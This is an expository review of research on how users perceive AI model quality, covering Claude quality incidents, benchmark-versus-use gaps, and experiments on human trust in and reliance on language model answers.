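Chen and colleagues argue that voters' standards rose as better models appeared. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from the start than those who first voted in 2023. Harder prompts could have produced some of this pattern. The rise remained after the researchers accounted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, but their data did not include the prompts themselves, so they could not fully rule out that explanation.

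Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 in about 78% of votes. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the beginning (20.6% compared with 19.4%). A fast model that people find adequate one year may therefore disappoint them the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

Sometimes, however, users' complaints are right. In August and early September 2025, many users said that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes by 12 September. In a fuller report that Willison quotes, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs that had "intermittently degraded" responses, and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. Its own evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting. In the worst hour, one of the bugs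 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

An average score is a poor way to detect intermittent faults. If a bug affected 16% of requests and spoiled a quarter of those answers, accuracy would fall by at most four percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance on a 100-question test. But a user who got one of the spoiled answers would notice at once if it was nonsense.

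Users complained in 2026 that the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had fallen, and one cause was an attempt to make it faster. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much less latency for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower it for simple tasks.

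OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users preferred faster responses, the opposite of what those users wanted. The type of work may explain the difference, since a coding agent's mistake can waste far more time than the wait. Most of the coding users had stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, so counting their choices would have suggested that they were content, despite what they said.

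Two other changes added to the problem. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model's final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. The company had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

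### What people ask assistants to do

A benchmark score matters more to users who often ask the kind of question the benchmark contains. Scale AI used language models to sort the prompts in its 2025 study by type and difficulty. Most were conversational, such as factual questions, small talk and writing requests. Coding made up 12.4% and reasoning problems 4.0%. Most prompts scored three or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, meaning someone with a college education or less could answer them.

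Scale AI also compared Claude models with and without extended reasoning. Voters preferred the reasoning versions on difficult prompts but had little preference on easier ones. Difficult prompts were too rare to give the reasoning versions a clear lead overall. A benchmark of difficult problems would have shown a much larger advantage than these votes did.

The results of *OptimalThinkingBench* show how large the difference can be. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 26.2 points on the hard set and 1.9 points on the easy set. For someone whose questions are 90% easy and 10% hard, the overall gain would be

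0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 26.2 ≈ 4.3 points,

or about a sixth of the gain on the hard set.

Scale AI's figures probably understate how often reasoning would help. Its difficulty scale reflects how much education a question requires, not how many steps the answer takes. Seating wedding guests so that certain relatives stay apart requires no special knowledge, so it would probably count as easy, as would the car wash question. Voters may also fail to notice when reasoning has corrected a mistake. The users were not typical of the public, since 89% had been to college.

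Benchmarks can also make models look more alike than they feel in use. When every model scores near 100% on easy questions, users instead notice speed, length or tone, which the scores don't measure. Small gaps in scores can still matter. At Claude Sonnet 4's error rates on the easy set, someone who asked 20 such questions a day would get a wrong answer about every two days without reasoning and about once a week with it.

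## How people judge a model from a few answers

Most people who try a new model have no benchmark score for their own kind of request, so they give it a few tasks and decide from the answers what else to use it for. This works well if the model fails where they expect it to. A weaker model with predictable failures could therefore be more useful to someone than a stronger model with surprising ones. Some people who call a small model dependable may mean that its failures are predictable.

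### When users choose the questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put the idea into mathematics. A benchmark's makers fix its questions in advance. If *p*(*x*) is the share of the test that question *x* makes up, and *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 when model *f* answers it correctly and 0 when it does not, the model's score is

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

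If one model correctly answers everything that another does, it can never score lower on this measure. But in ordinary use people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. If *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among the requests people bring to model *f*, its performance in use is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

A better model answers more questions correctly, but people may also start asking it things they would not have asked the old one.

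The human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), describes how people decide what to ask. It is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, *x*′. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to solve school arithmetic problems, but learn nothing about whether it knows Japanese literature.

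Vafa and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But people who see it handle the advanced calculus may assume it can handle the basic kind, while users of the first model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic. Suppose each user has ten questions of each kind:

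| Model | Questions the user asks it | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | 30 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The second model is less accurate in use, but it gives ten more right answers than the first, along with ten wrong ones. The user may still be better off with the second model if a wrong answer only wastes a minute, but would be better off with the first if the answers go straight into an engineering design.

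Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal can happen with almost any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question. The only conditions are that the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. The proof uses a hypothetical case in which people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, so it does not show that reversals are common.

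### What 18,972 judgements showed

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

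For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and asked mostly about those. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4. People evidently generalize in predictable ways. BERT's predictions also imply that people react more to failure, with a wrong answer changing someone's estimate for another question 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

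Some of these generalizations were mistaken. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it correctly track which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but it then failed on a nearly identical question.

The researchers next used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight models after seeing one answer from each. They scored each expectation as

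*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the probability people gave to its being right. The score is high when people expect the right answers to be right and the wrong ones to be wrong. The weight *α* determines how much the wrong answers count. Someone who would use a model only when at least 50% sure of its answer has an *α* of 1, and someone who needs to be 99% sure has an *α* of 99. The researchers scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for five of the models:

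| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 90% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use these models too widely.

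The figures support a weaker conclusion. The score in the last column depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and is roughly 1 minus the average probability people gave to those answers being right. That probability was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a difference of only one or two percentage points, based on BERT's estimates for 500 pairs of questions.

The scaling also means that making fewer mistakes does little to improve a model's score. The score measures how well people's expectations fit a model, not how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and another gets 50 wrong, and people find each mistake equally surprising. The two would have similar scores in the last column, although the second would mislead its users five times as often.

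The survey also differed from ordinary use because participants did not know which model they were judging and saw only one answer before revising an estimate. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Expecting a model to choose as a person would

A later paper, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), found a similar mismatch with GPT-4o on decisions that have no right answer. Participants made their own choices on problems about risk, waiting for a reward, generosity and strategy, then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the chatbot would choose as they had. People with more experience of AI made no better predictions, so practice alone may not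 correct the error.

In the paper's theory, a better AI can leave people worse off in another way. Suppose the loss from an AI's choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants, but the user sees only half of that distance. Making the choice without AI takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of 3.

| Distance of the AI's choice from what the user wants | Loss the user expects from AI | Actual loss from AI | What the user does | What it costs the user |
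|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | Chooses without AI | 3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 9 | Lets the AI choose | 9 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the AI has improved but the user's losses have tripled, because the AI now looks good enough to use when it isn't. The researchers measured how wrong people's predictions were, but not how much people would lose by acting on them.

### What people expect before they see any answers

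People also have expectations of AI before they see it answer anything. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied these expectations in 203 people for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). Participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI systems that scored about as well as the people did.

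A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average, they thought the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly in each set of 12 than they had themselves, and that another person had answered only 0.8 more. Participants also expected an AI's ability to vary less from subject to subject than a person's. People who expect this will be especially unprepared for a model that is very good at one subject and very bad at another.

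The other participants saw the real scores after every set, and their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions). Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than similarly accurate people. Users of a real assistant seldom see such scores, so they have to rely on the mistakes they notice.

### Why an easy mistake looks worse

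Kelly and colleagues analysed their results with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions. The theory assumes that the chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty, which explains why a mistake on an easy question seems so revealing.

Suppose strong students get 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while weak students get 88% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones right. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak sees the answer to one question:

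| What the teacher sees | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easy question | 14% |
| A wrong answer to a hard question | 36% |
| A right answer to an easy question | 53% |
| A right answer to a hard question | 81% |

A teacher is right to take a student's mistake on an easy question more seriously than one on a hard question. But the same reasoning fails for a model whose errors have little to do with what people find difficult.

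In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason this way about AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from school tests to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right overall and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

When 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance for a small reward, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

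Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. Based on the paper's estimates, failing a problem that people find easy lowered expectations by about five percentage points more than failing a hard one. Solving a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. People were therefore more likely to overreact to a success on a hard problem than to a failure on an easy one. For example, someone who has just read that a model solved a famous mathematical problem may trust it too much with an everyday task such as a guest list.

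In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and could learn from seeing whether each choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems. People were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, so the best strategy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

Even after 60 attempts, 34% of participants gave every problem to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". A humanlike manner may therefore encourage people to assume that an AI has humanlike strengths and weaknesses. Using the AI for every problem lowers the overall success rate from 72% to 66% if the two kinds of problem are equally common.

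### Strange mistakes and unnoticed ones

Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Half saw mistakes a person might make, and the others saw stranger ones. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install the seat, while a comparison of baby foods would be a stranger mistake. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

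After the strange mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. Few went on to use it, just 1.3% (about six people) in the first group and 3.3% (about 15) in the second. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the parents who turned away after a strange mistake may have missed a good service.

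The idea that mistakes on easy tasks reduce trust more than mistakes on hard ones predates chatbots. In experiments with an automated aid that helped people detect targets, errors on easy targets undermined trust in the aid. But mistakes on easy tasks may do more damage simply because people are more likely to notice them.

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) had 225 participants check labels that said whether a sentence described a jacket or a laptop. An easy sentence might mention pockets and a hood, while one that was impossible to classify might say only that the writer wanted something cheap. In three of the five conditions, eight of the 30 labels were wrong (73% accuracy). These conditions differed in which sentences were mislabelled. At the end, participants estimated how many labels had been right.

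| Sentences with the wrong labels | Labels that participants accepted while checking | Accuracy they estimated afterwards | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 66% | 73% |
| Difficult | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible | 86% | 78% | 73% |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that mistakes on easy items reduce perceived accuracy more than other mistakes do. This may be because people rejected nearly all the wrong labels on easy sentences but accepted many of those on ambiguous ones (second column). Some said they agreed with the label when in doubt. When the mistakes were on easy sentences, people estimated the accuracy at 66%, slightly higher than the share of labels they had accepted. They seem to have noticed more of the easy mistakes rather than counted each one as worse.

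If two assistants make the same number of mistakes, the one that makes them all on hard questions would seem better to someone comparing them, because that person may not catch them. The other assistant would seem worse for making its mistakes on easy questions, although these are easier to find and fix.

### What people would pay after seeing errors

The most direct test of whether mistakes on easy tasks reduce use found no clear effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 577 American adults, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and expected mistakes on easy tasks to discourage people more than mistakes on hard ones.

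The participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven with a fork. The tool failed one, three or five times, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Before each attempt, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and they earned ten cents for each correct guess. Afterwards they saw a summary of the results, including the error rate.

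They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. For each task, the software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This method encourages people to bid what the tool is worth to them, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, and who doesn't mind risk, should bid 30 cents.

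| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success that the bid implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors lowered the bids, as the researchers had expected, but the drop was small compared with the fall in the tool's success rate from 90% to 50%. This may be because people already had opinions of AI, disliked the risk of losing money, or doubted that they could write good instructions, which they had to write themselves in this phase.

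The kind of error made little difference to how much people bid. They bid an average of $0.23 after seeing the tool fail on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing it fail on hard ones. The difference was a little over one cent before rounding and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.161). It did not grow when people had seen several errors instead of one.

Two other results, however, suggest that easy errors do more damage than hard ones. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and easy errors hurt these ratings significantly more than hard ones did (*p* = 0.036). People who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs testing again. Both results are consistent with the idea that easy mistakes may affect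 people's opinions of AI more than their use of it.

The experiment may conflict less with the mathematics study than it seems. The extra five-point fall in expectations after an easy mistake would change these bids by only 2.5 cents. The researchers chose enough participants to detect a difference of about five cents, so they could easily have missed one half that size. Participants also saw the overall error rate, which may have kept them from giving easy mistakes extra weight, and they had no trouble noticing either kind of mistake. The result is still evidence against an effect so large that a few silly mistakes would make people abandon a tool.

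### Expected patterns and clear ones

To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of an AI's errors. Alignment is how well the pattern of errors matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. (Alignment has a different meaning in most writing about AI, where it refers to an AI's goals or values.)

Unlike a person, a calculator multiplies perfectly but can't read a sentence. People still rely on it without hesitation because everyone knows what it can do. Most people don't expect an AI to fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones, but they can learn this pattern if it is obvious. In the experiment, it was about as obvious as the opposite pattern, which may be why people bid about the same in both cases.

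By this account, errors with no visible pattern are the worst for users. If an assistant failed only on guest lists with double-barrelled surnames, its user could work around the problem. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that makes the pattern of errors harder or easier to spot. Their own experiment did not vary this, so their explanation fits the result but remains untested.

### When a weaker but predictable model is worth more

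*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) calculates the value of knowing where an AI is reliable. The theory arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its errors are small near those points and largest in the middle of wide gaps.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag more the farther apart the pylons are. If the gaps between pylons alternate between two metres and eight, the average gap is five metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is

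0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A test that counted each gap once would therefore make the bridge look safer than it is to walk across. Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to one metre and four metres. Every step would be safer, but the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, an AI can improve everywhere and still be much weaker in some areas than in the rest.

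Let σ²(*x*) be the expected squared error on task *x*, and let *q* be the largest error at which the AI's answer is still worth using. Using the AI on that task is worth

1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*,

where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and 0 is the value of doing without AI. The tolerance *q* is high when mistakes are harmless or easy to check, and low when they are costly.

A user who can't tell reliable tasks from unreliable ones has to use the AI for all of them or none. If *R* is the tolerance *q* divided by the average error, the AI is worth

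max(1 − 1/*R*, 0)

to that user. It is worth nothing if its average error is above the tolerance. A user who knows how reliable the AI is on each task can use it only where it helps. For that user it is worth the average of max(1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*, 0), which is always more than zero, because even a poor AI is good at something. Gans's formulas give these values:

| *R* (tolerance divided by average error) | Value if the user can't tell where the AI is reliable | Value if the user can tell |
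|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Gans uses the formulas to compare informed and uninformed use of the same AI, but they can also be used to compare two AIs. Suppose a weaker AI has an *R* of 0.75 and its user knows exactly where it is reliable, while a stronger AI has an *R* of 1.2 but is unpredictable. The weaker AI is worth 0.26 and the stronger one 0.17, even though the stronger one's average error is 38% lower. The stronger AI becomes worth more when its *R* reaches about 1.36, where its average error is 45% lower than the weaker one's. Predictability can therefore make up for a moderate difference in quality, but not a large one.

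The value of predictability also depends on the task. Tolerance for errors is high for a guest list, where the two columns are almost equal at an *R* of 3. It is far lower for the doses on medicine labels, where knowing which labels the AI misreads could decide whether it is worth using.

The right-hand column describes an ideal user, who knows exactly how reliable an AI is on every task. Nobody knows this in practice, and Gans shows that learning it from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways. Real users fall somewhere between the two columns. A model whose errors have a clear pattern would move them closer to the right-hand one.

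### Whether small models are easier to predict

This argument favours small models only if their failures are easier for people to predict than those of large models. Only one of these experiments, the survey by Vafa and colleagues, compared models by size, and it offers little support. People's expectations fitted the larger models better when the user needed to be 50% sure, and fitted the smaller ones only slightly better when the user needed to be 99% sure. The mathematics and decision experiments each tested a single OpenAI model, and the diagram and labelling experiments used staged errors.

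The consistency of small models doesn't answer the question either, because a model can make the same surprising mistake every time, as most models did in the car wash test.

A better test would show people the same number of answers from a current small model and a current large one, then ask which new everyday tasks each would get right. Comparing the predictions with the results would show which model people understood better. It would help to run the test both with and without the models' names, because people may expect less of a model they know is small and give it only simple tasks, as users of the arithmetic-only model did in the calculus example. The small model would then be more accurate in use because of its reputation, even if its errors were no easier to predict.

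Speed could help people learn a model's weaknesses, whatever its size. People in the trivia experiment needed 48 to 72 questions. If they took ten seconds to judge each answer, that would take about 10 to 14 minutes with a two-second wait per answer, and 56 to 84 minutes with a one-minute wait. They would also have to recognise which answers were wrong, and start again whenever the company replaced the model.

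## When people accept wrong answers and reject right ones

Someone who knows roughly how often a model is wrong still has to decide whether to believe each answer. They can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and becoming more suspicious usually leads them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that people checking models' answers often marked wrong ones as correct. Later experiments measured both kinds of mistake, and some tested ways to reduce them.

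### Measuring reliance on advice

Researchers can tell whether advice changed someone's mind only if they know what the person would have answered without it. In a common design, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposes measuring separately how often people follow correct suggestions and how often they override wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied both measures to a language model. They counted only questions on which the person's first answer differed from the model's, because when the two agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the model.

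They also divide the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which people follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Suppose a user answers a set of true-or-false questions and disagrees with the model on 40 of them. The model is right on 25 of the 40 and the user on 15. Four users might respond like this:

| User | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio | Final answers right, out of 40 |
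|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches to the model's answer | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 1.0 | 25 |
| Usually switches | 20 of 25 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 1.3 | 26 |
| Switches less than half the time | 15 of 25 (60%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3.0 | 27 |
| Never switches | 0 of 25 (0%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | – | 15 |

The third user is by far the best at telling good advice from bad, but gets only two more answers right than someone who always switches. If the model had been right on 35 of the 40, the third user, with the same percentages, would have got 25 answers right, while someone who always switches would have got 35. A user can therefore judge advice well and still do worse than someone who accepts everything. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often confuse reliance with the quality of the resulting decisions.

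Simple agreement with an AI is even less informative. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on them varied.

Other measures compare a person's confidence with the model's accuracy. The expected calibration error groups answers by how confident the person was and averages the gaps:

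error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |confidence − accuracy|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. If a user is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 25 are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. This user's confidence is off by an average of 20 percentage points.

### What models know and what people think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether an answer is right. Chat products usually don't show them, so users have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose this way.

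In the first of two experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right one had received the higher estimate, which would be 50% of the time if people were guessing.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
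|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained much more information. They also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no way to know this. All three models are now obsolete.

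In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. They scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses, a difference that could easily be chance. A user could therefore trust a model more just because it writes more, as voters on preference leaderboards seem to.

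The model's wording strongly affected people's confidence in its answers, which was lowest when it wrote that it was not sure, higher when it was "somewhat sure", and highest when it was sure. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own probabilities, to estimate the effect of a system whose wording always did. Nobody used such a system, but in this simulation people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

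Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They could answer these questions after seeing the model's response, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one. People can check an alphabetical list themselves, but they may need another source to check an answer about university physics.

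### Following an answer without thinking

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave, describes what happened when people could consult a model whenever they liked while answering seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is five minutes.

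In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. This second group consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the model's influence because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they saw the advice. Comparing these results with those of people working alone gives a better estimate. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, compared with 71.0% for people whose model gave right answers and 31.5% for people whose model gave wrong ones. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and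 right advice raised it by about 25. People with the model were also more confident (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no independent thought. They point out that it can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person. They made GPT-4o give wrong answers far more often than usual, so their experiment shows how people respond to wrong answers but doesn't measure how often ordinary use harms them.

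AI advice also makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

### Consultants on two assignments

Professionals make the same mistake on their own kind of work. In a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, researchers randomly assigned consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model and is now obsolete.

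The researchers gave 385 consultants an 18-part assignment that suited GPT-4, with tasks ranging from thinking of ideas for a new shoe to outlining a magazine article about the work. Another 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The interviews included details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had both the spreadsheet and the interview notes.

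| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with an introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe assignment: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Shoe assignment: time to reach the last part | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand assignment: correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand assignment: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand assignment: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe assignment, consultants with GPT-4 did more, worked faster and had their work rated over 30% higher by graders. On the brand assignment, they also worked faster and wrote more coherent recommendations, but were wrong more often. The graders who rated coherence did not know the right answer, and they rated work done with AI higher even when its conclusion was wrong. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they were argued could easily have been misled.

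The introduction may have made things worse by encouraging consultants to use GPT-4 more, although the gap between 71% and 60% could be due to chance. The larger loss is well established, but it comes from one assignment that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The result does not show how often consultants face such assignments, and a current model might get this one right.

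### Why people sometimes reject good advice

Researchers have studied the opposite mistake for longer. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described the reverse, algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people without special expertise gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

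The two findings describe different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm fail, while people who have seen no mistakes may expect an algorithm to be accurate. Algorithm appreciation weakened when people compared the algorithm's estimate with their own instead of another person's. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

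Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, summarise evidence on two other factors: whether a task seems to need human judgement and how much is at stake. Castelo and colleagues found that people discount algorithms' advice on tasks they consider subjective, even when algorithms do better. In experiments by Filiz and colleagues, about 71% of participants chose an algorithm for less serious decisions, but only 51% did so for more serious ones. Using an algorithm less when more is at stake makes sense only if the alternative is more accurate.

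These results suggest that people will readily accept an alphabetical list from an AI, since the task is objective and matters little, and be more wary of its advice on medical treatment. But most of this research predates chatbots, which can explain a wrong answer fluently. People may also hesitate to consult a chatbot and then accept whatever it tells them. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people didn't consult the model on nearly half of the questions, but when they did, they followed most of its wrong answers.

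### How a better model could lead to worse work

Qi and Wang argued in an August 2026 paper that people who overestimate AI may get less done with a more capable model. The paper contains a mathematical model but no experiment.

In the model, a worker spends a fixed time *t*₀ setting up each project, and the AI attempts it. The worker then spends time *t* reviewing the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *s* is its scale and *α* is how much scale helps with this kind of work. If the AI fails, the review fixes the problem with probability 1 − e^(−*t*). The project therefore succeeds with probability

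*p* = 1 − e^(−*αs* − *t*),

and in *C* hours the worker completes

*p* × *C* / (*t* + *t*₀)

projects correctly. More review raises the success rate but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows the AI's scale but has to guess *α*, and chooses the review time that would be best if the guess were right.

Suppose setting up takes ten minutes, ten minutes of review fixes 63% of failures, and the worker has eight hours. The table compares a worker who knows the true *α* with one who thinks it is three times as high.

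| AI's actual success rate | Success rate the second worker expects | Correct projects, accurate belief | Correct projects, overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 27% | 16.1 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 49% | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| 30% | 66% | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 88% | 24.0 | 24.0 |

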